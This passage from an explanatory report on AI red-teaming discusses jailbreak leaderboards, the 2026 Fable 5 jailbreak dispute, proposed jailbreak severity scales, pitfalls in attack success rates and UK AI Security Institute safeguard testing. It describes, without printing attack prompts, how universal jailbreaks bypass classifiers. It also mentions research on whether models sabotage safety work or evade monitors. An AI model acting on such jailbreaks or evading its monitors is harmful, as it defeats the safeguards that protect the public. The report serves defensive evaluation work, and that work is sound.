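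The claim that computing costs keep testing small is much weaker for short questions to a chatbot. Both of Gautam and colleagues' runs together cost about as much as an hour of a specialist's time, and testing another model costs less than the price of a lunch, which is cheap enough to repeat with every release. F5 added sixteen models to its index in a single monthly update, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself. Regular rankings like these suggest that red-teaming isn't limited to short campaigns before a launch, although a standard set of attacks is better at finding old weaknesses than new ones.

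FAR.AI tested the models after their release. It attacked Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, when customers were already using it. A larger computing budget would have paid for more attacks that week, but only Anthropic could have given FAR.AI earlier access or shown it which safeguard had blocked each attempt.

Outside researchers also need permission to attack a model and a safe way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has a direct interest in better arrangements but also first-hand experience of the problem. A researcher who fears losing an account or facing a legal complaint may not run a test, even if it would cost only $100.

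Expertise is the scarcest resource when testers need to know whether an answer is dangerous. FAR.AI had two specialists review each of the 180 most technical requests at the start, and even they partly disagreed about the requests on chemistry and explosives. Scale AI's *Fortress* also uses experts mainly at the start, with more than 1,010 prompts written by specialists and a separate marking scheme for each. AI models then grade the answers, so the experts' work can be reused on every new model.

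This approach works best for recognising answers that look detailed and relevant. The five FAR.AI employees who labelled answers were experts in red-teaming, not in weapons, and they were told to judge whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check. FAR.AI did not have specialists make that check, so some of its successful jailbreaks may have produced confident but wrong answers. It cites recent research suggesting that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't show that any particular answer was correct. The automated graders did worst in biology, where they missed a third of the answers that FAR.AI's staff had marked as successful jailbreaks.

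## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the search for a severity standard

FAR.AI could count jailbreaks without deciding how dangerous each one was. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous a single finding was, and customers lost access to Anthropic's newest model for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but classifiers redirected risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme Anthropic ran before the release.

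### From release to suspension

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions, and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was public. The company said a true jailbreak had to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with a task such as a sophisticated cyberattack.

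Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had also been testing the model. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On Thursday evening, Amazon called Trump administration officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

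Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., told the company to take both models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) describes the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models from the market.

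The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

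On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* confirms those dates and reports that the models returned with more limits.

### What the finding was worth

Anthropic argued that everything Amazon's researchers had obtained was available to attackers elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, and it names eight of those models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

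The company also argued that the finding had barely reached dangerous material. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin, and it had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to answer a blocked request without producing anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind.

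The comparison with other models is the most specific public evidence about the finding. But Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the result, ran the comparison itself and published it only after more than two weeks of negotiation. The comparison also covers what Amazon's researchers got from the model, which may be less than a determined attacker could have got with the same method.

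The administration seems to have been more worried about the second possibility. David Sacks, a presidential technology adviser, said a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that officials feared the models' advanced hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. If so, Anthropic was assessing the output in the report, while the government was assessing the model behind the safeguard that had just failed.

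Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the matter with the company.

Amazon has not said how serious it thought the finding was. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. Its call to senior officials suggests that it took the finding seriously, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the call is weaker evidence that Amazon was alarmed.

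Most outside specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The signatories accepted that Anthropic's most advanced models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said other models could do the work described in Amazon's report.

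These reviewers know the field well, but they had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic chose Moussouris, and many of the signatories work in jobs where a strong model is useful. An unnamed source told Axios that choosing her had made the dispute worse because the administration regarded her as a political opponent. A review by a body both sides had accepted beforehand would have been harder to dismiss.

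Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's repair lends this a little support. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

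*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concluded while Fable 5 was still offline that the severity of the weakness remained contested. It attributed this to the lack of an established process for assessing such reports. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian-language article in Компьютерное Обозрение, relays a Politico report that the US government and Anthropic agreed the government had no clear tools for judging a case like this, and began drafting common criteria.

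### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale applies only to cybersecurity. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so two CJS-2 findings are together less serious than one CJS-4 finding.

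An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon that gain could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
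| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs great skill with language models and many retries | It works at once, and the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

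Capability gain is scored first because a finding that gets zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Suppose a jailbreak makes the detective publisher's chatbot name the murderer in a novel whose plot summary is in every online encyclopedia. The capability gain is zero because the reader could have looked up the name, even though the safeguard failed.

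If the gain is above zero, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows assessors to raise this level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but not to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

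Unreliable output reduces the capability gain. If a model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real, the attacker still needs an expert. This makes the scale more demanding than the method used by FAR.AI's graders, who counted detailed answers.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model is assumed to be able to, so the gain and the severity are both high. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, or later readers cannot tell what it meant. The fall to zero doesn't break the rule against lowering a level,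 because the assessor is making a fresh calculation against new tools.

Anthropic's own test results would probably put the Amazon finding at CJS-0. That rating might have helped in June but would not have ended the argument. The administration could have replied that the right question was what else the technique might unlock, or that Anthropic had chosen the comparison models. Running such comparisons also takes time, and Anthropic's source said the company had 90 minutes.

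The order of the rules gives the developer a good deal of influence. The developer cannot argue a calculated level down, but if it also scores the capability gain, it can end the process before that rule applies. An outside assessor could correct this by repeating the comparison. In the draft, Anthropic asks for criticism of the scale and invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks, but it doesn't assign the scoring to an independent body.

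### Criticism and the Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic's proposal borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which computer security has used for about two decades as a common scale for rating the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. Organisations used the severity score alone to decide what to repair first, although it does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable. The newsletter cites research that found this method no better than choosing flaws at random. A US federal directive has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances.

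Jailbreak scores have the same weakness. One technique might work against both a shop's customer service chatbot and an agent that can change the shop's live systems. Jailbreaking the agent is far more dangerous, but none of the four axes measures what the model can access. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to add this information themselves, and doubts that most will.

A second complaint is about who writes the rules. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* expresses unease about one developer setting terms for the industry. It agrees that the Amazon finding was minor at most, but concedes that it knows few of the specifics. Resilient Cyber would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, do the work. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which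 also covers problems such as tampering with training data. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

CNAS had proposed four different axes in June. Its *universality* resembles Anthropic's breadth, *unlocks* is how dangerous the content is, and *diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, *depth*, has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that keep working over a conversation or an agent's long task. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess each reported jailbreak by reproducing it and trying it on models across the industry, and then to match the government's response to the risk. This would address the problem of companies grading themselves, provided the agencies had enough skilled staff to do it quickly.

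In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, as Tom's Hardware notes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but the publication could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it.

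The Forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It groups the first two as severity and the others as likelihood, then combines the two groups into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again limits the rating. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain when the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A 3 for scope requires the technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

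Tom's Hardware reports that, under the Forum's framework, a zero means a company's normal policies and ordinary security ratings are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that the company should ignore it. The industry still had no standard in force in early December, as the framework was a draft open for comment until 21 December and the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime.

Neither draft solves a problem with measuring an attacker's gain against what is already available. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly protected model, a jailbreak of a well-protected one adds little and scores low. FAR.AI, for example, had found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for about $58 each. Such scoring reasonably reflects the immediate risk, but if every developer follows it, each has less reason to fix a weakness that its rivals share. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard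 Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) argues instead that protection at one company is not enough, because attackers can move from one model to the next.

### Why success rates don't compare

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time, but a campaign can involve thousands of attempts. The results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, which depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Two companies with equally secure models could therefore correctly report rates of 1% and 87% if one counted single attempts and the other counted sets of 200.

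Anthropic's figure for its new classifier has the same ambiguity. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had up to a 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried 200 times would have up to an 87% chance of getting an answer. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might detect someone making 200 attempts. The percentage doesn't measure how useful those answers are or how likely the user is to be detected.

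The average also hides differences between requests. Suppose a test contains 100 forbidden requests and attempts succeed 1% of the time on average. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries each one 200 times will get answers to about 87 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the same attempts will get an answer to only one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. Even a request that succeeds on only 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The gap may therefore have had more to do with the number of tries than with the methods.

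They also tested Meta's Llama 2, a small model from 2023, by sending it 160 plain requests up to 50 times each, with no special attack. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but it suggests that some of the success researchers credit to clever attacks comes from repeated attempts.

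The choice of requests matters as much. Researchers in the earlier study wrote those 160 requests to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first plain attempt, depending on the model. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies, such as a question about how adult websites charge subscribers. A high success rate on such a list shows mainly that the models answer harmless questions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

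Grading errors can make equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose two models each give a forbidden answer to half of all attacks, and an automated grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are then 46% and 60%, so the second model looks much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give evidence that grading errors do vary between models in practice. Graders often mistook one older Claude model's particular way of answering safely for compliance, but seldom made that mistake with other models.

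They recommend defining precisely what the test measures, using the same definition for every system, checking that a compliant answer to each request would be harmful, and publishing the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack method. Few studies publish these error rates. Doing so would add to the cost, because people have to label a sample of answers from every model.

Some public results now state the number of attempts. iAfrica reports that on Gray Swan's tracker, instructions hidden in outside material compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Knowing the number of attacks helps readers interpret these rates. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, the 2.3% would rise to about 27% within 200 attacks. Gray Swan (2026) also lets others examine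 its results, which makes grading mistakes easier to find.

Two companies could test their models with the same number of attempts, requests and graders, and the test could still have little relevance to how people use the models. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned against relying on single-prompt tests and refusal rates, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

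### MLCommons' resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI, has tried to fix most of these conditions in advance. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Testers first send a model a set of hazardous requests without jailbreaks and record the share of safe answers. They then apply well-known public jailbreaks to the same requests and grade the answers the same way. The resilience gap is the first share minus the second. A model that answers safely 95% of the time without jailbreaks and 75% of the time with them has a gap of 20 percentage points.

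Subtracting the baseline accounts for requests that get unsafe answers without a jailbreak. If a model already gives unsafe answers to 40% of the plain requests, that 40% isn't attributed to the jailbreaks. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test.

The gap is misleading if read alone. A model that falls from 60% safe answers to 55% has a gap of five points, but it is less safe under attack than the model that fell from 95% to 75%. Goel and colleagues therefore also report a grade for each condition. They use the same graders for both, but Chouldechova and colleagues show that the same graders can make different errors on different material. Some jailbreaks produce confused or invented answers that a grader mistakes for real help, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

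Version 0.5 was also a draft. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the results do not cover closed models such as Claude or GPT. They published the results without the models' names, so customers cannot use them to choose a model. The underlying safety test uses single exchanges in English. MLCommons planned a fuller version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026.

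The benchmark may be most useful to a company as part of a routine. Goel and colleagues suggest setting the largest acceptable gap for each hazard before a release, and testing again when the model changes or a new class of attack appears. A manager then knows when to retest and when to hold the product back, though someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

The marking schemes in Scale AI's Fortress test leave the grader less discretion, because each consists of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. Scale AI also pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless version, because a model that refused everything would otherwise appear perfectly safe. For example, a test that counted only blocked attacks would record Fable 5's new classifier as an improvement and miss that it interrupts ordinary programming more often.

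### What makes an adversarial example valuable

Benchmarks measure how well a model resists known attacks, but they don't determine which new findings deserve attention. The bounty programme 0DIN pays for jailbreaks that pass a threshold, and according to its *Quantifying the Unruly*, it wanted to compare them by more than their novelty. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula that scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors affected counts for 25% of the score and the share of tested models affected for 15%. How well the technique transfers to other subjects and how dangerous the output is count for 30% each.

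A technique that affects every vendor and model therefore earns four points regardless of how dangerous it is. On Anthropic's scale, the same breadth could lower its rating. If an attacker can already get the same help from several other models, breaking one more may bring no gain, and the finding then stays at level 0. Each approach suits its purpose, since 0DIN is looking for weaknesses that many companies share, while Anthropic wants to know how urgently to respond to a jailbreak of its own model.

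At least six criteria compete in the cases so far.

| Criterion | What it asks | Where it has mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Did anyone know of this flaw? | The second DEF CON challenge |
| Severity | How much harm does the output make possible? | The Anthropic and Frontier Model Forum scales |
| Breadth | How many requests, tasks or models does it affect? | Bounties for universal jailbreaks; 0DIN |
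| Reproducibility | Can someone else make it work again? | The process that CNAS proposes |
| Realism | Would an actual user or attacker do this? | Microsoft's tests with ordinary users |
| Usefulness for repair | Can the developer fix it and check the fix? | OpenAI's regression tests |

Novelty and realism often conflict. A jailbreak that has circulated online for a month is no longer new, but more people can use it, so it gets the top score for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. A method that took a specialist 100 hours to invent may interest researchers more but be less urgent for the company.

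Severity conflicts with breadth when a narrow technique produces one very dangerous result. A bounty for universal jailbreaks would pay nothing for that technique, while Anthropic's rule about raising a level exists partly for such cases. Severity can also conflict with reproducibility. If a model helps with a serious attack once in 500 tries, the problem is hard to study, and the developer may not be able to tell whether a repair worked. By the rule of three, the attack would have to fail about 1,500 times in a row after the repair to show that the rate had probably fallen below one in 500.

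The easiest findings to fix aren't always the most important. A developer can block a particular wording in an afternoon and report success. But a weakness that comes from a useful ability, such as understanding faulty code, may be impossible to fix without damaging that ability. That is a reason to treat the weakness as more serious, but it also gives the company reason to doubt that reporting it helps. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute faced a version of this problem.

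Some findings don't fit these scales. For example, Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, which are of no use to an attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues defend this exploratory kind of red-teaming, in which testers look for problems nobody had thought of and don't try to measure how often they occur. One example can prove that a problem exists. Scoring every finding with a single number would probably undervalue such work.

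### Effects on payment, sharing and repetition

Sponsors find it easiest to pay for what they can define. Anthropic's early bounties could promise a price because participants had to get answers to a fixed list of questions. Someone who finds a narrow or unfamiliar flaw can't predict whether a company will pay for it, and so has reason to look for something else. Published severity levels could let sponsors set prices for narrower findings, though they would also push people towards whatever scored highest. Both drafts cover only cybersecurity, so they wouldn't help someone who spends a week testing a model for bad medical advice.

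Anthropic's discoverability axis further complicates payment. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the maximum if anyone can read about it. This accurately reflects the danger to the public, but if a company paid by severity level, publishing a jailbreak could raise the reward for it. To avoid this, a programme would need to score each finding as it stood when submitted or pay separately for confidentiality.

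Without severity criteria, people are also less sure whom to tell about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise the lack of safe reporting channels, note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 export order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. A developer that expects a minor finding to shut down its product has a reason not to report it. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, and a shared severity scale would let others check which jailbreaks qualify.

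A company with thousands of old attacks also has to choose which ones to rerun on each new model. If it has recorded only that they succeeded, it can't easily pick out those that still matter. If it also recorded what each attack unlocked, how many attempts it took and which tools could do the same at the time, it could score the attack again later. Some scores would drop to zero, as Log4Shell's does in Anthropic's example, and testers could spend their time on the other attacks.

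## A government red team: the UK AI Security Institute

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed over Fable 5, they had no technical assessor that both had agreed to trust. A public body with its own red-teamers could fill that role, because it has no models to sell and doesn't need a developer's money. The most prominent such body is the UK AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first test.

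The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later changed its name. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it is much less likely than most outside researchers to run short of computing power.

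Only part of this money pays for attacks on safeguards. The institute also studies what models can do in cybersecurity and biology, how they influence people and whether they might evade human control. It gives out more than £15 million in research grants as well. Its description of its resources doesn't include the size of the safeguards red team or its members' pay. Even five full-time people, each working about 1,700 hours a year, would work 8,500 hours in total, nearly twice the estimated hours spent on Anthropic's two-month bounty.

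The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on about two years of research into more than 30 advanced systems, or more than one a month, although not every system went through every kind of test. The red team's page on the institute's website lists 13 articles from February 2025 to September 2026, with no gap as long as four months. Early articles were mostly about safeguards against misuse. Later ones also cover whether models would sabotage safety research and how well AI companies' internal monitors withstand attack.

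### Access by agreement

The institute sees unreleased models because developers choose to show them. Around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Safety Institute. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has since secured access agreements with the major developers. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

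Developers that cooperate can give the institute a great deal of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the institute received to test safeguards against biological misuse: unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans accounts, so that testers could examine the others separately.

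Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar arrangements. Testers could see the scores Anthropic's classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell even from a failed attempt whether they were getting closer. Participants in the two-month bounty got much less feedback.

This access makes testing faster but less like a real attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute found some failures that a malicious user without its access and expertise would have had much more trouble finding. A jailbreak found this way shows that a weakness exists, but not how soon a criminal would find it.

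### Safeguards measured in expert hours

The institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert red-teamer takes to develop a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must reliably draw out forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. By December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The hours needed varied widely between systems, which a pass-or-fail test would not have shown.

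The most striking difference was between two leading systems, released six months apart, that the institute tested for biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time. On the second, the work took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The institute reports this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed.

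*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives several of the same figures. Davies works on the institute's jailbreak team, which looks for new attacks. The comparisons show how much the time depends on what the testers attack.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | 40 |
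| Two developers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

A developer can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while people online post jailbreaks of the same model, because the safeguards and the jailbreaks may concern different kinds of request. The institute credits most of the improvement to companies' investment in defences. In results from its contest with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily be harder to break unless its developer also works on the safeguards.

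Davies calls the time it takes to break a model a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure shows why. The tester broke the first system in ten minutes using a weakness somebody else had already discovered, while the seven hours on the second included inventing the attack. The figure fairly compares how long each attack took the tester that day, but if someone published the second attack, the next person might need only ten minutes for that system too.

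The published comparison also lists only one time for each system, although another expert might have taken two hours or twenty. Testers improve with practice too. Davies says his team has answered every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so an hour of its work probably achieves more than it did two years earlier. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As programs take over more of the search, expert hours could fall while computing costs rise, and the institute would need to report both.

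The hours that the institute's experts need to break a model's safeguards do not directly measure danger. The institute warns that a jailbroken answer may be inaccurate or of no use to a beginner, and it expects that a beginner would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It argues for strengthening safeguards, even though its own experts will eventually break them, because the delay is useful. While the most capable models are hard to misuse, governments and companies have time to prepare for when cheaper and less protected models can do the same things.

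### Six hours on GPT-5.5

In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, so a failure of its safeguards could have mattered more than in most earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

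OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had what the company calls "a configuration issue". OpenAI doesn't say what was wrong or whether it offered a corrected version. The company released GPT-5.5 without the institute's confirmation.

OpenAI has other evidence that its final safeguards work. Outside red-teamers found cyber jailbreaks in separate campaigns, and the launch configuration blocked all the serious ones that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI doesn't say whether these included the institute's jailbreak.

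OpenAI doesn't say what another round with the institute would have involved either, so this is a rough estimate. OpenAI would first have had to supply a version with the same settings as the one it was about to release. The institute could then have rerun its jailbreak, with variations, on all the original requests. This would have shown whether the repair stopped the old attack, but the testers would still have had to look for a new one.

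Suppose the experts find a universal jailbreak of the old safeguards once every six hours on average, with the same chance of success every hour. If the updates made no difference, the testers would still have a 37% chance of finding no jailbreak in another six hours. By the rule of three, they would need to search for 18 hours without finding one to bring that chance down to 5%. Three people could do this in a day, which would cost $1,800 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist.

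A rate estimated from one jailbreak is unreliable, and 18 hours of searching without finding another would show only that the new safeguards were better than the old ones. To show that experts need at least 100 hours on average, the institute would have to search for 300 hours without success, which would take one person seven and a half weeks. If the testers found another jailbreak, OpenAI would have to fix it and the testers would have to search again. The delay to the release would probably cost the developer more than the testers' wages.

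### What a rolling programme changed

The institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI describes it as a continuing collaboration, not tied to any one launch. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers in response to their results.

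The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix its products, others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks that worked against its monitors and used them to test later versions of those monitors.

According to OpenAI, the institute believed that the complete system had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible towards the end, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have noticed an ordinary customer trying to build one and eventually banned the account. A count of expert hours doesn't reflect this improvement, because the testers worked with account bans switched off, so warnings didn't stop them.

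In the 2025 test, the institute found several mistakes in product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI had time to correct them. In the GPT-5.5 test, however, a configuration issue prevented the final check.

This comparison is imperfect because the 2025 programme covered biology and the GPT-5.5 test covered cyberattacks. The institute had also worked closely with OpenAI for about a year by the time it tested GPT-5.5. A continuing relationship evidently does not guarantee enough testing time before each launch, and the institute ran short of time again with GPT-6 Astra.

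Anthropic's experience suggests that ongoing testing also affects how a company fixes flaws. Government testers examined several versions of its constitutional classifiers before and after deployment. After they found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just that attack. Anthropic says that long collaborations let outsiders learn a system well enough to find more complex faults, and that the teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

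Anthropic and OpenAI published these accounts on the same day and chose the examples themselves. Neither company describes a finding it decided not to fix. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, across three campaigns, but gives no hours for the institute's work. Outsiders therefore can't tell which approach found more per hour.

### The smaller US center

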